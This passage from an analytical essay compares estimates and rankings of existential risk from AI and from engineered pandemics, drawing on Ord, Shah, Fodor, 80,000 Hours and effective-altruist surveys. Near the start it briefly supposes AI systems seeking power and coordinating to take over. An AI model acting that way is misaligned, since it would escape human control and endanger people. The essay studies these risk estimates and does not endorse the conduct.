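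The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to the section on AI, with which he strongly disagreed. He saw no reason why an AI couldn't be socially skilled through a screen, as people were during the pandemic. Using Fodor's four steps with his own probabilities, he got:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

The 5% is low because he expected many AI systems to exist at once, with no single system able to dominate. For the same reason, he thought Fodor had chosen the wrong scenario, and he preferred one in which a large fraction of AI systems seek power and coordinate to get it. He gave this scenario a 10% chance if advanced AI is developed, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8%.

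The ratio depends on whose figures we combine:

| AI estimate | With Ord's pandemic estimate (3.3%) | With Fodor's pandemic estimate (0.0002%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | 3 | 50,000 |
| Shah, 8% | 2.4 | 40,000 |
| Fodor, 0.05% | 0.015 | 250 |

Pandemics come first only for somebody who accepts Fodor's doubts about AI and rejects his doubts about pathogens. (Shah's figure of about 1% would also put them first if combined with Ord's pandemic estimate, but he thought that calculation missed the more likely route.) That combination of views may be natural for someone who distrusts speculative arguments, since pandemics had many precedents and AI takeover had none. But it requires a specific judgement that the case for AI risk is the weaker one, which general scepticism about large numbers doesn't provide.

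There is also a reason to doubt ratios as extreme as 250. A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* objected to a tiny estimate of extinction from nuclear war on the grounds that giving almost any weight to a more pessimistic model would raise it a great deal. The same applies to Fodor. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in Fodor's figures and gives the remaining 1% to Ord's:

- AI: 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015
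- Engineered pandemics: 0.99 × 0.000002 + 0.01 × 0.033 ≈ 0.00034

The ratio falls from 250 to about 4.5. With even this slight doubt about Fodor's model, nearly all of the estimated pandemic risk comes from Ord's number. The ratio is also close to Ord's again, although both risks are still far lower than he estimated.

A commenter called Vasco made the estimate that prompted the objection. He put the risk of extinction from nuclear war 843,000 times lower than the figure he attributed to Ord, and the risk from volcanoes about 15 million times lower. Ord considers nuclear war ten times as likely as volcanoes to end humanity's future, while Vasco's figures make it about 175 times as likely to cause extinction. Here too, drastic cuts to both estimates widened the relative gap between them without changing their order. The two cases match only by coincidence, because objections don't affect all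 risks equally, and another critic's could easily reverse the order.

One general objection counts more against whichever risk ranks first. If someone makes several noisy estimates and picks the largest, it is more likely than the others to be too high, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. AI is at the top of Ord's table, and he agreed with his interviewers that his highest estimates tend to go to the least precedented risks, where the uncertainty is greatest. Correcting for this effect would probably reduce the AI estimate by more than the pandemic one, and because AI leads by only three to one, the correction wouldn't have to be large to matter. Longtermists were still arguing about the absolute size of the risks in June 2026, when someone asked in the title of a forum post whether top existential risk estimates were 50,000 times too high. If both estimates were too high by the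 same factor, the ratio between them would still be three to one.

### Ord's revision and later forecasts

Ord revisited his estimates in the 2024 talk. He thought that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He described the changes in pandemic and AI risk as mixed, with no clear overall direction. He gave no new numbers and said that none of the old ones had moved very far. His ratio therefore stayed at roughly 3, four years after COVID-19 and more than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

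For each risk, he gave reasons to think it had risen and reasons to think it had fallen. COVID-19 had shown that public health institutions were weaker than he had believed, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He was also excited about better air filtration and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown pathogen early.

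On AI, he worried that the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, but he was encouraged by new interest from governments. He also took some comfort from the shift to language models, which were not inherently agents and had learned a great deal about human values from text. The leading systems of 2019 had been game-playing agents, similar to those in his takeover scenario. This reassurance has since weakened. Another commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* soon pointed out that AI companies were already building agents out of their language models, and expected more bad news of that kind within five years.

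In his discussion of pandemics, Ord included language models that help people make pathogens. He thought they would speed up the existing spread of dangerous skills. Counting this danger as AI risk instead would raise his ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk.

In a later interview with Wiblin, he doubted that self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion, and thought that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. He still took the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to support a moratorium on superintelligence. A delay of ten or twenty years makes little difference to whether such AI arrives within a century, so these views don't imply that he had come to rank AI below pandemics.

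Ajeya's 2025 figures give a ratio of AI risk to biological risk between about 7 and 30. This is much higher than Ord's ratio because her AI estimate is two to three times his, and her biological estimate ranges from just below his to less than a third of it.

The ratio of estimated AI risk to engineered pandemic risk was 2.5 in 2008, 3 in 2019 and 2024, and 7 to 30 in 2025, but these figures are not reliable evidence that AI's lead was widening, because they were measured so differently. The 2008 ratio comes from a conference survey about extinction. The 2019 and 2024 ratios come from Ord, who was considering all existential catastrophes over a hundred years. The 2025 range comes from Ajeya, who divided the overlap between AI and biology in her own way. If she already held these views in 2019, the whole rise after Ord would come from asking a different person.

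Larger samples also have problems. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately on shorter-range questions. Vasco noted that 10 of 161 participants, four experts and six superforecasters, put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero. If a participant does this for engineered pandemics, that person's AI-to-bio ratio can't be calculated. A median for the whole group avoids this problem, but it depends on how many sceptics the organisers recruited.

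Of the people cited here, only Ord judged the same risks by the same definition before and after the pandemic. Both times, he put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics.

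## 80,000 Hours' problem rankings

80,000 Hours has published versions of its list of world problems since 2014. The list ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them, whereas the 2008 survey and Ord's book estimated how likely each risk was to end in catastrophe.

| Version | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Inside "global catastrophic risks", third of eleven causes | Inside the same entry |
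| 2016 | First of ten, "recommended" | No higher than "sometimes recommended" |
| 2017 | 27 points, "first tier" | About 22 or 23 points (a reconstruction, explained below) |
| March 2020 | First, by 80,000 Hours' later account | "Recommended", among the most pressing problems |
| 2026 | First and second | Third |

### From one entry to two

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) put AI and biosecurity in a single entry on global catastrophic risks, as examples of new technologies that might turn out to be especially dangerous, so it didn't rank one against the other. The entry scored 4 out of 5 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness, and came third behind research on priorities and the promotion of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours warned that the scores were only relative and did not correspond to any scale, so they can't be turned into ratios.

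The first sign of a ranking is in 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges*, an undated page that must be from 2014 or later because it recommends Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The page mentions biological threats as one example of a catastrophic risk, alongside nuclear war and runaway climate change, and gives AI several paragraphs. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that AI might not be the most immediately pressing issue, but thought it could be especially dangerous compared with the other risks and was among the most neglected.

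80,000 Hours gave biosecurity its own profile in April 2016 and announced it in *Why and how to use your career to work on biosecurity* (2016). The profile covered both natural and engineered pandemics. The AI profile came out the same month, with *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). So biosecurity's lack of a separate entry before 2016 isn't evidence that it ranked low.

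AI ranked ahead of biosecurity once 80,000 Hours had profiles of both. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* summarises the 2016 results, in which AI was rated highest and developing-world health lowest, at over a thousand times less promising. According to the summary, 80,000 Hours "recommended" only three of the ten areas: AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research. It "sometimes recommended" the rest, which would include biosecurity if it was among the ten.

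80,000 Hours writes on its current list that it has ranked both advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016. That may be true if "top" means anywhere on a short list of the world's problems, but it omits that 80,000 Hours put AI in a higher category than biosecurity in 2016.

### How the scoring worked

Open Philanthropy created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. It splits the good that an extra dollar or worker does into three parts:

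- Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they put into it.
- Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem. The less there is, the larger the percentage increase that one more dollar brings.

Multiplying the three parts gives the good done per extra dollar. Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scored each part on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers, so a problem's total is the sum of its three scores. A lead of d points implies 10^(d/2) times as much good per extra worker, which is ten times for two points and about three times for one.

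80,000 Hours scored problems for scale, neglectedness and solvability against fixed benchmarks. A problem that carried a 1% risk of extinction got 14 points for scale, and one with a 10% risk got 16. A problem that received $10 million a year in spending got 8 points for neglectedness, and each tenfold increase in spending lowered that score by two. A problem got 4 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it.

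In the 2017 AI profile, Wiblin scored the problem 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 to 10% and annual funding at $10 million, and estimated that doubling that effort would remove around 1% of the risk.

We can check the total by multiplying the inputs directly. The midpoint between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2%. Doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem, so one more person would add about a hundredth to the effort:

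0.032 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000032, or about 1 in 300,000.

80,000 Hours' own conversion from total scores gives the same answer for 27 points. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 300,000 would be a very large amount of good for one person to do, but the organisation cautioned that such absolute figures were extremely approximate. It preferred to use the scores to compare problems.

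### The change of method in February 2017

80,000 Hours revised parts of these definitions in February 2017. It replaced a qualitative judgement of solvability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. It also stopped counting effort that might help by accident and counted only work intended to solve the problem. It lowered the value it placed on economic growth in rich countries and added a separate measure for growth in poor ones.

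The changes to economic growth should not have affected AI or biosecurity, whose scale came from the risk of extinction. The change to neglectedness could have mattered more for biosecurity. Ordinary medicine and public health do a lot to protect against pandemics without aiming to prevent an existential catastrophe, and leaving them out makes the field look more neglected. But 80,000 Hours meant to correct for this under solvability, because extra deliberate work achieves less where others have already taken many of the good opportunities by accident.

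AI stayed ahead of engineered pandemics in 80,000 Hours' rankings. It had the highest rating in 2016 and was in the first tier in 2017, and *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes it as the organization's top problem since 2016.

### The size of the gap

The same reference points give a rough total for biosecurity. The scores in the right-hand column below are reconstructed from 80,000 Hours' later descriptions of the field. Any biosecurity score that 80,000 Hours published in 2017 should replace these estimates.

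| Criterion | AI, 2017 score | Biosecurity, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 14 to 15 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 4 |
| Solvability | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 22 to 23 |

The neglectedness score comes from *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, the profile that replaced the 2016 one. It estimates current spending at billions of dollars a year, or about $1 billion after adjusting for how well the money is targeted, which scores 4 points. The profile also rates progress as "moderately tractable". 80,000 Hours gave AI the same rating at one point, so the table gives both problems the same solvability score.

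Scale is the hardest score to reconstruct. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts the risk at up to 1 in 100 over the next hundred years, which would earn 14 points. Pandemics would need 15 to match AI on scale.

AI's total is 4 or 5 points higher than biosecurity's. On this scoring, one more person working on AI would do between 100 (10^(4/2)) and about 300 (10^(5/2)) times as much good as one more person working on biosecurity.

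Neglectedness accounts for 4 of those points. AI scored so far ahead mainly because people spent about a hundred times less on it. This is why the ratio is so much higher than Ord's 3, which compares only the probabilities of catastrophe. Someone could accept a ratio of 100 here and still think engineered pandemics were as dangerous as AI.

Disagreements about solvability probably wouldn't reverse the order. Even if biosecurity scored the same as AI on scale, it would need a solvability score of 8 to tie with AI, and a score of 8 means that doubling current spending would solve the problem completely.

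The $1 billion figure is easier to dispute. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* criticises existing work for often overlooking risks of this magnitude. If only $100 million a year goes to work that helps against the very worst pandemics, biosecurity scores 6 points for neglectedness, and the ratio falls to between 10 and about 30. AI is still ahead, but a few other adjustments could remove its lead.

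### From numbers to words

The AI scores seem to have stayed in use for some time. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff criticised an evaluation dated to 2018 in which AI again scored 15 for scale and 4 for solvability. Sadoff gives neglectedness as 7 out of 10, which is probably a slip, since the scale went up to 12. Sadoff objects that a speculative threat can outrank a real one because anybody can attach a large number to it. This is a serious objection to ranking AI above tuberculosis, but it is less useful for deciding between AI and engineered pandemics, since nobody has seen an existential catastrophe of either kind.

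The biological profile of March 2020 used verbal ratings instead. It rated the potential impact of work on the problem "very large" and the problem itself "somewhat neglected" and "moderately tractable". It also called catastrophic biological risks "among the most pressing problems to work on", which is clearly stronger than the 2016 rating of "sometimes recommended", although the categories had changed in between. The profile came out as COVID-19 was spreading, so it could count as either before or after the pandemic. Either way, biosecurity's standing had risen, while AI was already first and could not rise further.

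AI received the same three ratings as biosecurity. The forum post *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k priorities list* quotes them as very large impact, somewhat neglected and moderately tractable. The post's author was puzzled that AI ranked so far above factory farming, which had similar ratings. AI's lead over biosecurity is more puzzling, because their ratings were identical. "Somewhat neglected" evidently covered both a field with around $100 million a year and one with around $1 billion. 80,000 Hours was still ranking AI first, but the verbal ratings alone don't show this.

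### Who decides the order

Vasco, the forum user who had estimated a very low risk of extinction from nuclear war, later asked 80,000 Hours how it arrived at its rankings. Arden, the director of its website, replied that she surveyed staff and outside advisers about their personal rankings, discussed the list with colleagues, and then decided how to combine their views, without a formula or a vote. She acknowledged that her own views would probably have an outsized influence, though she aimed for a list that the whole organisation could support.

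She also wrote that the numbers were dropped because the estimates behind them weren't really driving the organisation's views and suggested a misleading sense of precision. So the ratio of 100 to 300 is a consequence of the 2017 scores, rather than of a prior belief at 80,000 Hours that AI was a hundred times better to work on. The order of the problems is much better evidence of what the organisation believed than the size of the gap between their scores.

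Even the order is less informative than a decade of consistent results might suggest, because Arden started from the previous list and adjusted it for new evidence. This is sensible with two research staff, but it means that AI's first place in one year was partly a reason for its first place in the next. We should count the run since 2016 as one early judgement that nobody later saw enough reason to overturn.

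The list is also not independent of the other evidence. Commenters noted that the six advisers named on the organisation's website included Ord and Rohin Shah, whose estimates both put AI ahead. Arden replied that 80,000 Hours consulted many other people it didn't list, and that it had trouble finding experts in particular fields who were credible, known to the organisation and willing to give their time.

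80,000 Hours also influences the views of other effective altruists. Vasco cited the 2022 survey of effective altruists, in which 58% of about 3,480 respondents called 80,000 Hours an important factor in their getting involved. If many of them learned from its list that AI came first, their later agreement adds little evidence beyond the list. 80,000 Hours also helped to run some of the surveys of the movement's leaders, so those aren't completely independent of it either.

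At least one longtermist close to the organisation's thinking disagreed with the order. Sandberg, who co-wrote the report on the 2008 survey, plotted the scored list on his blog in *Best problems to work on?* and then gave his own ranking of existential risks for humanity as a whole, with nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. He ranked them partly by urgency, and thought AI might still come first for research groups such as his own at the Future of Humanity Institute, which could do something about its neglect. The post is undated, but he wrote as if the numerical scores were current.

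Vasco suggested replacing the single ranking with several. He guessed that biological risk would rank first for reducing global catastrophic risk over the next few decades, and that AI would rank first for reducing extinction risk this century. The 2008 survey showed the same pattern.

### Concentration on AI since 2025

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. Two months later it reorganised its list of problems, adding a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top and removing the entries on effective altruism, institutional decision-making and global priorities research, which it found hard to compare with problems such as pandemics.

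When Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the 80,000 Hours list in January 2026, power-seeking AI was first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. The menu on the organization's website had the same order in June.

Biosecurity ranks third partly because AI now takes up two places, which pushes it down, and partly because 80,000 Hours removed two of the three areas it listed as "recommended" in 2016, which moves it up. Neither change required a new view of pandemics. The relevant comparison is between biosecurity and the main AI entry, which ranks higher, as it did in 2016.

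80,000 Hours published its AI and pandemic profiles in the same month, and it rated AI higher that year. Its 2026 career guide could suggest that pandemics once ranked first, because it describes the organisation moving from global poverty to factory farming, then to existential risks such as engineered pandemics, and finally to AI.

80,000 Hours has since come to favour AI more strongly. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile written after 2020, gave AI a label of its own, "highest priority", and called it a bigger threat to humanity's long-term flourishing than any other known issue. By then, the organisation estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%, the top of the 2017 range. On its current list, 80,000 Hours writes that AI could be the most consequential development in history, and that it no longer actively investigates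 problems unrelated to AI. It expects its views on those problems to go out of date. This applies less to biosecurity, because the organisation gives extra weight to dangers that interact with AI, including bioweapons.

All this suggests that the gap between AI and engineered pandemics has grown, at least in attention. The old scoring formula gives a different result because AI has become much less neglected. 80,000 Hours now says that fewer than 10,000 people work on AI risks worldwide, and according to its career guide, about 1,000 of them work on alignment and control. Under the 2017 rules, a problem scores 6 points for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it and 4 if 10,000 do. Engineered pandemics receive $1–2 billion a year, which gives them a score between 3.4 and 4.

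If AI scores 16 for scale, to match the 10% estimate, pandemics stay at 14, and solvability is still 4 for both, then AI's total is between 24 and 26 and biosecurity's is between 21.4 and 22. This makes AI's marginal priority 10 to 200 times that of biosecurity, compared with about 300 times in 2017 on the same assumption about pandemics. So by the organisation's former method, AI's lead has narrowed, and most or all of what remains could come from scale, whereas the lead used to come mainly from neglectedness.

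80,000 Hours would have good reason not to accept this as its current view. It now argues that AI could cause problems soon and might affect every other issue on the list, and neither consideration had its own score in 2017.

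## Surveys of effective-altruist leaders

80,000 Hours ranked problems using the judgement of its small staff and advisers. A wider group met each year at the EA Leaders Forum, a private gathering hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for executives, researchers and other experienced staff from effective-altruist organisations. Attendees filled in surveys in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and similar events ran surveys in 2020 and 2023. Of the three surveys before COVID-19, only the 2019 survey asked about AI and biosecurity separately.

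### One fund for both risks

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the results of the first survey, which was meant to include someone from every organisation that had full-time staff and had been founded by committed effective altruists. Of the 44 people asked, 38 answered, most of them at the forum in Oakland, California, in August 2017. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the next year's results, when 37 of 55 people answered, mostly in June.

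Both surveys asked about causes using four donation funds, which covered global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the effective altruism community. In 2018 respondents estimated how large a donation to each of the other funds would do as much good as $1,000 given to the community fund. By the median estimate, the Long-Term Future Fund was about 1.7 times as cost-effective as the community fund and more than 30 times as cost-effective as the global health fund. A year earlier the median respondent had rated the long-term and community funds equally, at 20 times the cost-effectiveness of the global health fund.

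These answers show that the leaders were mostly longtermists, but not how much weight they gave AI relative to biosecurity, because both fell under the long-term future. The 2017 survey also asked which problems deserved priority beyond those the four funds already addressed. One respondent wrote "Biosecurity", and none of the published answers mentioned AI. That respondent may have thought of the long-term fund as mainly an AI fund, but a single one-word answer is very weak evidence.

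The questions about staff are more useful. In 2017, 14 respondents thought the movement as a whole needed more people with technical expertise in AI, and 9 thought it needed more biologists or other life scientists. In 2018 the counts were 19 and 3. The ratio between them rose from 1.6 to 6.3, but it doesn't measure how respondents ranked the two causes, because the question is about shortages of particular skills. Someone who wanted much more work on pandemics might well have chosen "government and policy experts", which was the most popular choice for the movement in both years.

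In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one person to the community who could get a particular job. Four of the five jobs concerned AI or biosecurity:

| Job the new person could get | Median value | Ratio to the biosecurity job |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $2.5 million | 2.6 |
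| Senior AI-related security post in the US government | $2.5 million | 2.6 |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $1.43 million | 1.5 |
| Research on catastrophic biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $0.95 million | 1 |

These figures measure marginal priority, and AI is ahead on all three comparisons. However, only 18 people answered, and their answers overlapped a great deal. A tenth of them valued the biosecurity researcher at $3.8 million or more. 80,000 Hours also warned that the figures depend on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. The jobs also differ in more than their subject, so a senior government post could be worth more than a research post even to someone who considers the two risks equal.

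### The 2019 allocation

Around 1 July 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours sent the next survey to 56 people, and 33 answered. This was about six months before the first reports of COVID-19.

Respondents answered a new question about what "(rough) percentage of resources" the effective altruism community should devote to each of a list of cause areas over the next five years. They were to think of those resources as some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible donations from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people.

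The list had two AI entries, one for work that would matter if advanced AI came soon ("shorter timelines") and one for work that would matter if it came later. On average, respondents gave 18% to the first and 9% to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The two AI entries together received about 30%, a little over three times the share for biosecurity. Counting only the shorter-timelines entry would understate that ratio as 2.

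All the long-term causes together received 54%. So AI took more than half of the longtermist share, and biosecurity took about a sixth.

This is the clearest evidence from leaders before the pandemic, and it shows that AI already ranked above biosecurity on this measure before 2020. But an ideal share of resources doesn't directly measure importance. Somebody who thinks AI is ten times as important as biosecurity might still give it only three times as much, because the best projects in any field get funded first and further money does less good. The share also reflects how neglected each field is, and governments already fund a good deal of pandemic preparedness.

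The survey's organisers gave little weight to the exact percentages because most people probably chose them very quickly, but the written comments are consistent with the order. One respondent thought the movement's most pressing problem was a lack of "Things for longtermists to do other than AI and bio", which suggests that these were already the two standard options. Others feared that the movement was overfunding AI or betting too heavily on it, and one of them thought AI would probably fall short of expectations. None of the published comments makes the same complaint about biosecurity.

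The 2019 figures show where AI stood relative to biosecurity that year, but they can't be combined with the earlier figures to show a trend. CEA judged that the categories had changed too much since 2018 for a comparison to be worthwhile, and a ratio between AI and biosecurity jobs measures something different from a ratio between budget shares.

### The dispute over invitations

Critics objected each year that the forum did not represent effective altruists as a whole. In 2019 a commenter on the published results complained that the respondents' organisations looked like a selection of longtermist groups, especially those focused on AI. By the commenter's count, about half the respondents were based in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Global poverty groups were mostly missing. The commenter worried that readers would see leaders giving about 30% to AI without realising that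 the sample might have left out people who favoured other causes.

CEA's executive director conceded much of this. He explained that one staff member had drawn up a long list with suggestions from outside advisers, three people including himself had voted on each name, and that staff member had then made the final decision. He thought their own networks had probably biased the list. He also thought that calling the event a "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake, and that a fairer description of the attendees was "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together". He said that CEA had a history of promoting longtermism in somewhat underhand ways, and that he wanted it to be more neutral between causes in future.

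The organisers said in partial defence that they had looked for people shaping the direction of the whole movement, and that an excellent malaria charity might employ nobody interested in doing that. Three of the seven organisations the commenter had named as missing did have somebody on the invitation list, but those people either stayed away or left the survey blank.

In response to the broader criticism, Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, compared the forum's shares with the causes that the movement's most engaged members favoured and found a close match. Commenters replied that people unpersuaded by longtermism might have left the movement, which would produce the same match.

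Nearly all of this argument is about how longtermism compares with other causes, and who was invited clearly affects that comparison. After the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked people who worked on global health or animal welfare the fund question. Adding their answers to the leaders' reduced the long-term fund's advantage over the global health fund from more than 30 times to 10 times.

It is much less obvious that a broader guest list would have changed the order of AI and biosecurity. Suppose another 33 people had answered in 2019, all specialists in global health or animal welfare, and each had given 3% to AI and 1% to biosecurity. The averages would have fallen to 16.5% and 5%, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity would still have been about 3.3. These specialists might instead have preferred biosecurity, because pandemics threaten people who are alive now. If they had given 2% to AI and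 6% to biosecurity, the ratio would have dropped to about 2.1. But the common account is about what longtermists believed, so an event that mostly attracted longtermists is a better sample than a balanced one would have been.

Having too many AI specialists among the respondents would be a more serious problem. Of the organisations named in the 2019 survey, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on AI, and each had one respondent. No named organisation worked only on biosecurity. Most of the others that dealt with catastrophic risks, such as Open Philanthropy with six respondents and the Future of Humanity Institute with four, covered both AI and biosecurity.

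We can test how much this could matter by making extreme assumptions. If all 33 people answered the question and both AI specialists gave everything to AI, the averages without those two would be about 25.5% for AI and 9.6% for biosecurity, a ratio of 2.7. Three more respondents came from organisations so small that CEA withheld their names. If all three were also AI specialists who gave everything to AI, removing all five would lower the ratio to about 1.7.

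CEA would have needed to survey 18 more biosecurity specialists for the two risks to receive equal shares, assuming each specialist gave 50% to biosecurity and 10% to AI.

These calculations can't correct for the possibility that, at organisations covering both risks, CEA tended to know and invite the people who cared most about AI. Such a preference could have inflated the ratio, but it would have had to be strong to reverse the order, and nobody in the dispute claimed that CEA was choosing AI people over biosecurity people.

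The survey also partly duplicates the evidence from Open Philanthropy's and 80,000 Hours' own rankings and grants, because nine of the 33 respondents worked at those organisations. Other respondents may have followed the two organisations' lead. In the 2023 survey, respondents rated how far their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

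### The 2020 survey

At the EA Coordination Forum in 2020, the average ideal share was 28% for AI and 9% for biosecurity, a ratio of 3.1. The forum had a narrower focus than its predecessor and a higher proportion of staff from longtermist organisations.

The 2020 results are undated, but they were probably collected after the pandemic began. In a post published on 11 May 2020, Todd regretted that the 2019 list had no entry for near-term causes such as climate change and mental health, and hoped that this would "be fixed this year". The 2020 list did include such an entry. Todd also comments briefly on the 2020 results in the post, but he most likely wrote it before the survey and added the comment later. The previous three forums all took place between June and August, which also suggests a date well into the pandemic.

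Leaders may have answered this survey during the worst pandemic in a century, but biosecurity's average share was 9%, the same as the summer before. Perhaps COVID-19 didn't change their minds because they had expected something like it. They may also have reasoned that governments would now spend far more on pandemics, which would offset any increase in their concern. In both surveys, AI's average share was about three times biosecurity's.

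### 2023 and after

The 2023 Meta Coordination Forum was for people who do "meta" work, which means building the movement and comparing causes rather than working on one directly. Of the 45 people invited, 41 filled in a survey, most of them in early August, and 38 answered the question about causes, which still listed biosecurity separately.

| Survey | AI | Biosecurity | AI-to-bio ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
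| Leaders Forum, 2019 | about 30% | 9% | about 3.3 |
| Coordination Forum, 2020 | 28% | 9% | 3.1 |
| Meta Coordination Forum, 2023 | 47% | 12% | 3.9 |

The table overstates how much both risks gained after 2020, because the 2023 shares exclude meta work, which that survey covered in a separate question. In 2020 meta work took 23% of the total. Leaving it out and rescaling the other 2020 shares gives 36% for AI and just under 12% for biosecurity. On this basis, biosecurity's share hardly changed between 2020 and 2023, while AI's rose by about 11 percentage points. The list of other causes changed between the two surveys, so it is hard to tell which of them lost ground to AI.

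The new wording could also have affected the answers. In 2019 the entries were for "positively shaping AI" and for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness in general. In 2023 they were for reducing existential risk from advanced AI and from pandemics and biotechnology. The 2023 wording should have excluded ordinary pandemic preparedness from the biological entry, and it excluded work on AI's benefits from the AI entry. It is hard to know which entry narrowed more.

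The increase in the ratio of AI's share to biosecurity's, from 3.1 to 3.9, is small enough to be partly due to chance. Individual answers in 2023 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for AI and 6 for biosecurity. If we treat the 38 respondents as a random sample of the people CEA might have invited, chance could have moved the ratio by nearly 1 in either direction. The 2020 ratio is similarly uncertain, and the two groups of guests were different. The increase in AI's share is more convincing than the increase in the ratio.

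One respondent suggested that pandemic preparedness could connect more with established institutions, so that valuable work would not need the movement's scarce resources. Someone with that view could give biosecurity a low share and still consider the risk very serious. A few others wanted AI safety to become a separate movement, and they might have given AI a lower share for a similar reason.

The gap in attention between AI safety and biosecurity was wider than the gap in their shares. The 2023 survey had a whole section on how effective altruism and AI safety should relate to each other, and no equivalent for biosecurity. Justen, Base and Li also sent a companion survey to 54 AI safety experts. They explained that leaders were asking how far to go "all in" on AI safety instead of keeping the usual spread of causes. They told the experts to assume that AI safety was already getting 30%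 of the movement's resources, and asked what it should get over the next year or two. Nineteen experts replied, and those who answered this question directly gave figures from about 20% to about 100%.

The assumed 30% probably anchored some of the replies, and the organisers had picked people who already worked on AI, so it is surprising that some of them wanted less than 30%. One doubted that the field was using its extra resources well and suggested 25%. The experts gave no figure for biosecurity, so their answers can't extend the series, but any who meant 100% literally were leaving nothing for biosecurity.

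The 2023 shares appear to be the latest that cover both risks. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* gathered answers from 25 forum attendees and focused on funding needs, skills and the value of new hires.

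## Surveys of the wider effective-altruist community

The leaders' surveys drew at most a few dozen answers each. The EA Survey is far larger, because anyone who identifies as an effective altruist can fill it in online. Rethink Charity and later Rethink Priorities have run it in most years since 2014. Many respondents aren't longtermists, and up to 2019 respondents named global poverty as the top priority more often than any other cause.

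### The list of causes before 2018

In 2014 respondents could only give a yes-or-no answer for each cause, according to Moss and Schmiess (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*. Since 2015 they have rated each cause on a five-point scale:

- 1: it should get no resources.
- 2: it isn't a priority, but should get some resources.
- 3: it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
- 4: it should be a near-top priority.
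- 5: it should be the top priority.

The surveys listed AI from the start and added biosecurity in 2018, together with nuclear security and an entry for other existential risks. Only two surveys before the COVID-19 pandemic, those of 2018 and 2019, therefore compare AI with biosecurity directly.

In the 2015 and 2017 surveys, a longtermist worried about pandemics would most naturally have chosen the option for the far future apart from AI. In 2017, 150 people named that option as the top priority and 237 named AI. Even if all 150 had been thinking of pandemics, AI would have led by about 1.6 to 1. The actual lead could have been smaller, since some people who cared about pandemics may have chosen global poverty, which includes health.

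### Results from 2018 and 2019

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* had a sample of 2,601 effective altruists, of whom 2,455 rated at least one cause. It reports that 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women named AI as the top priority. Men made up 71% of the 2020 sample, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*. If the proportion was similar in 2018, about 19% of all respondents chose AI, roughly 4.7 times the 4% who chose biosecurity. Even if everyone had chosen AI at the same rate as women, it would have had more than twice as much support as biosecurity.

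The ratings were much closer. AI and biosecurity were each rated as a top or near-top cause by between 31% and 48% of respondents, so neither could have led the other by more than about 1.5 to 1 on that measure. Both had a median rating of 3.

In 2019, 2,033 of 2,513 people rated at least one cause. They answered before COVID-19: the forum copy of the results, Dullaghan and Cuddington's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, links to another report on the survey from 5 December 2019. By average rating, the order was:

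1. Global poverty
2. Cause prioritisation (research on which problems matter most)
3. AI risk
4. Climate change
5. Biosecurity

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that at least 44% of respondents rated each of five causes, including AI and biosecurity, as a top or near-top priority. Global poverty reached 62%, but no other cause exceeded about 49%, so AI and biosecurity were within about five percentage points of each other.

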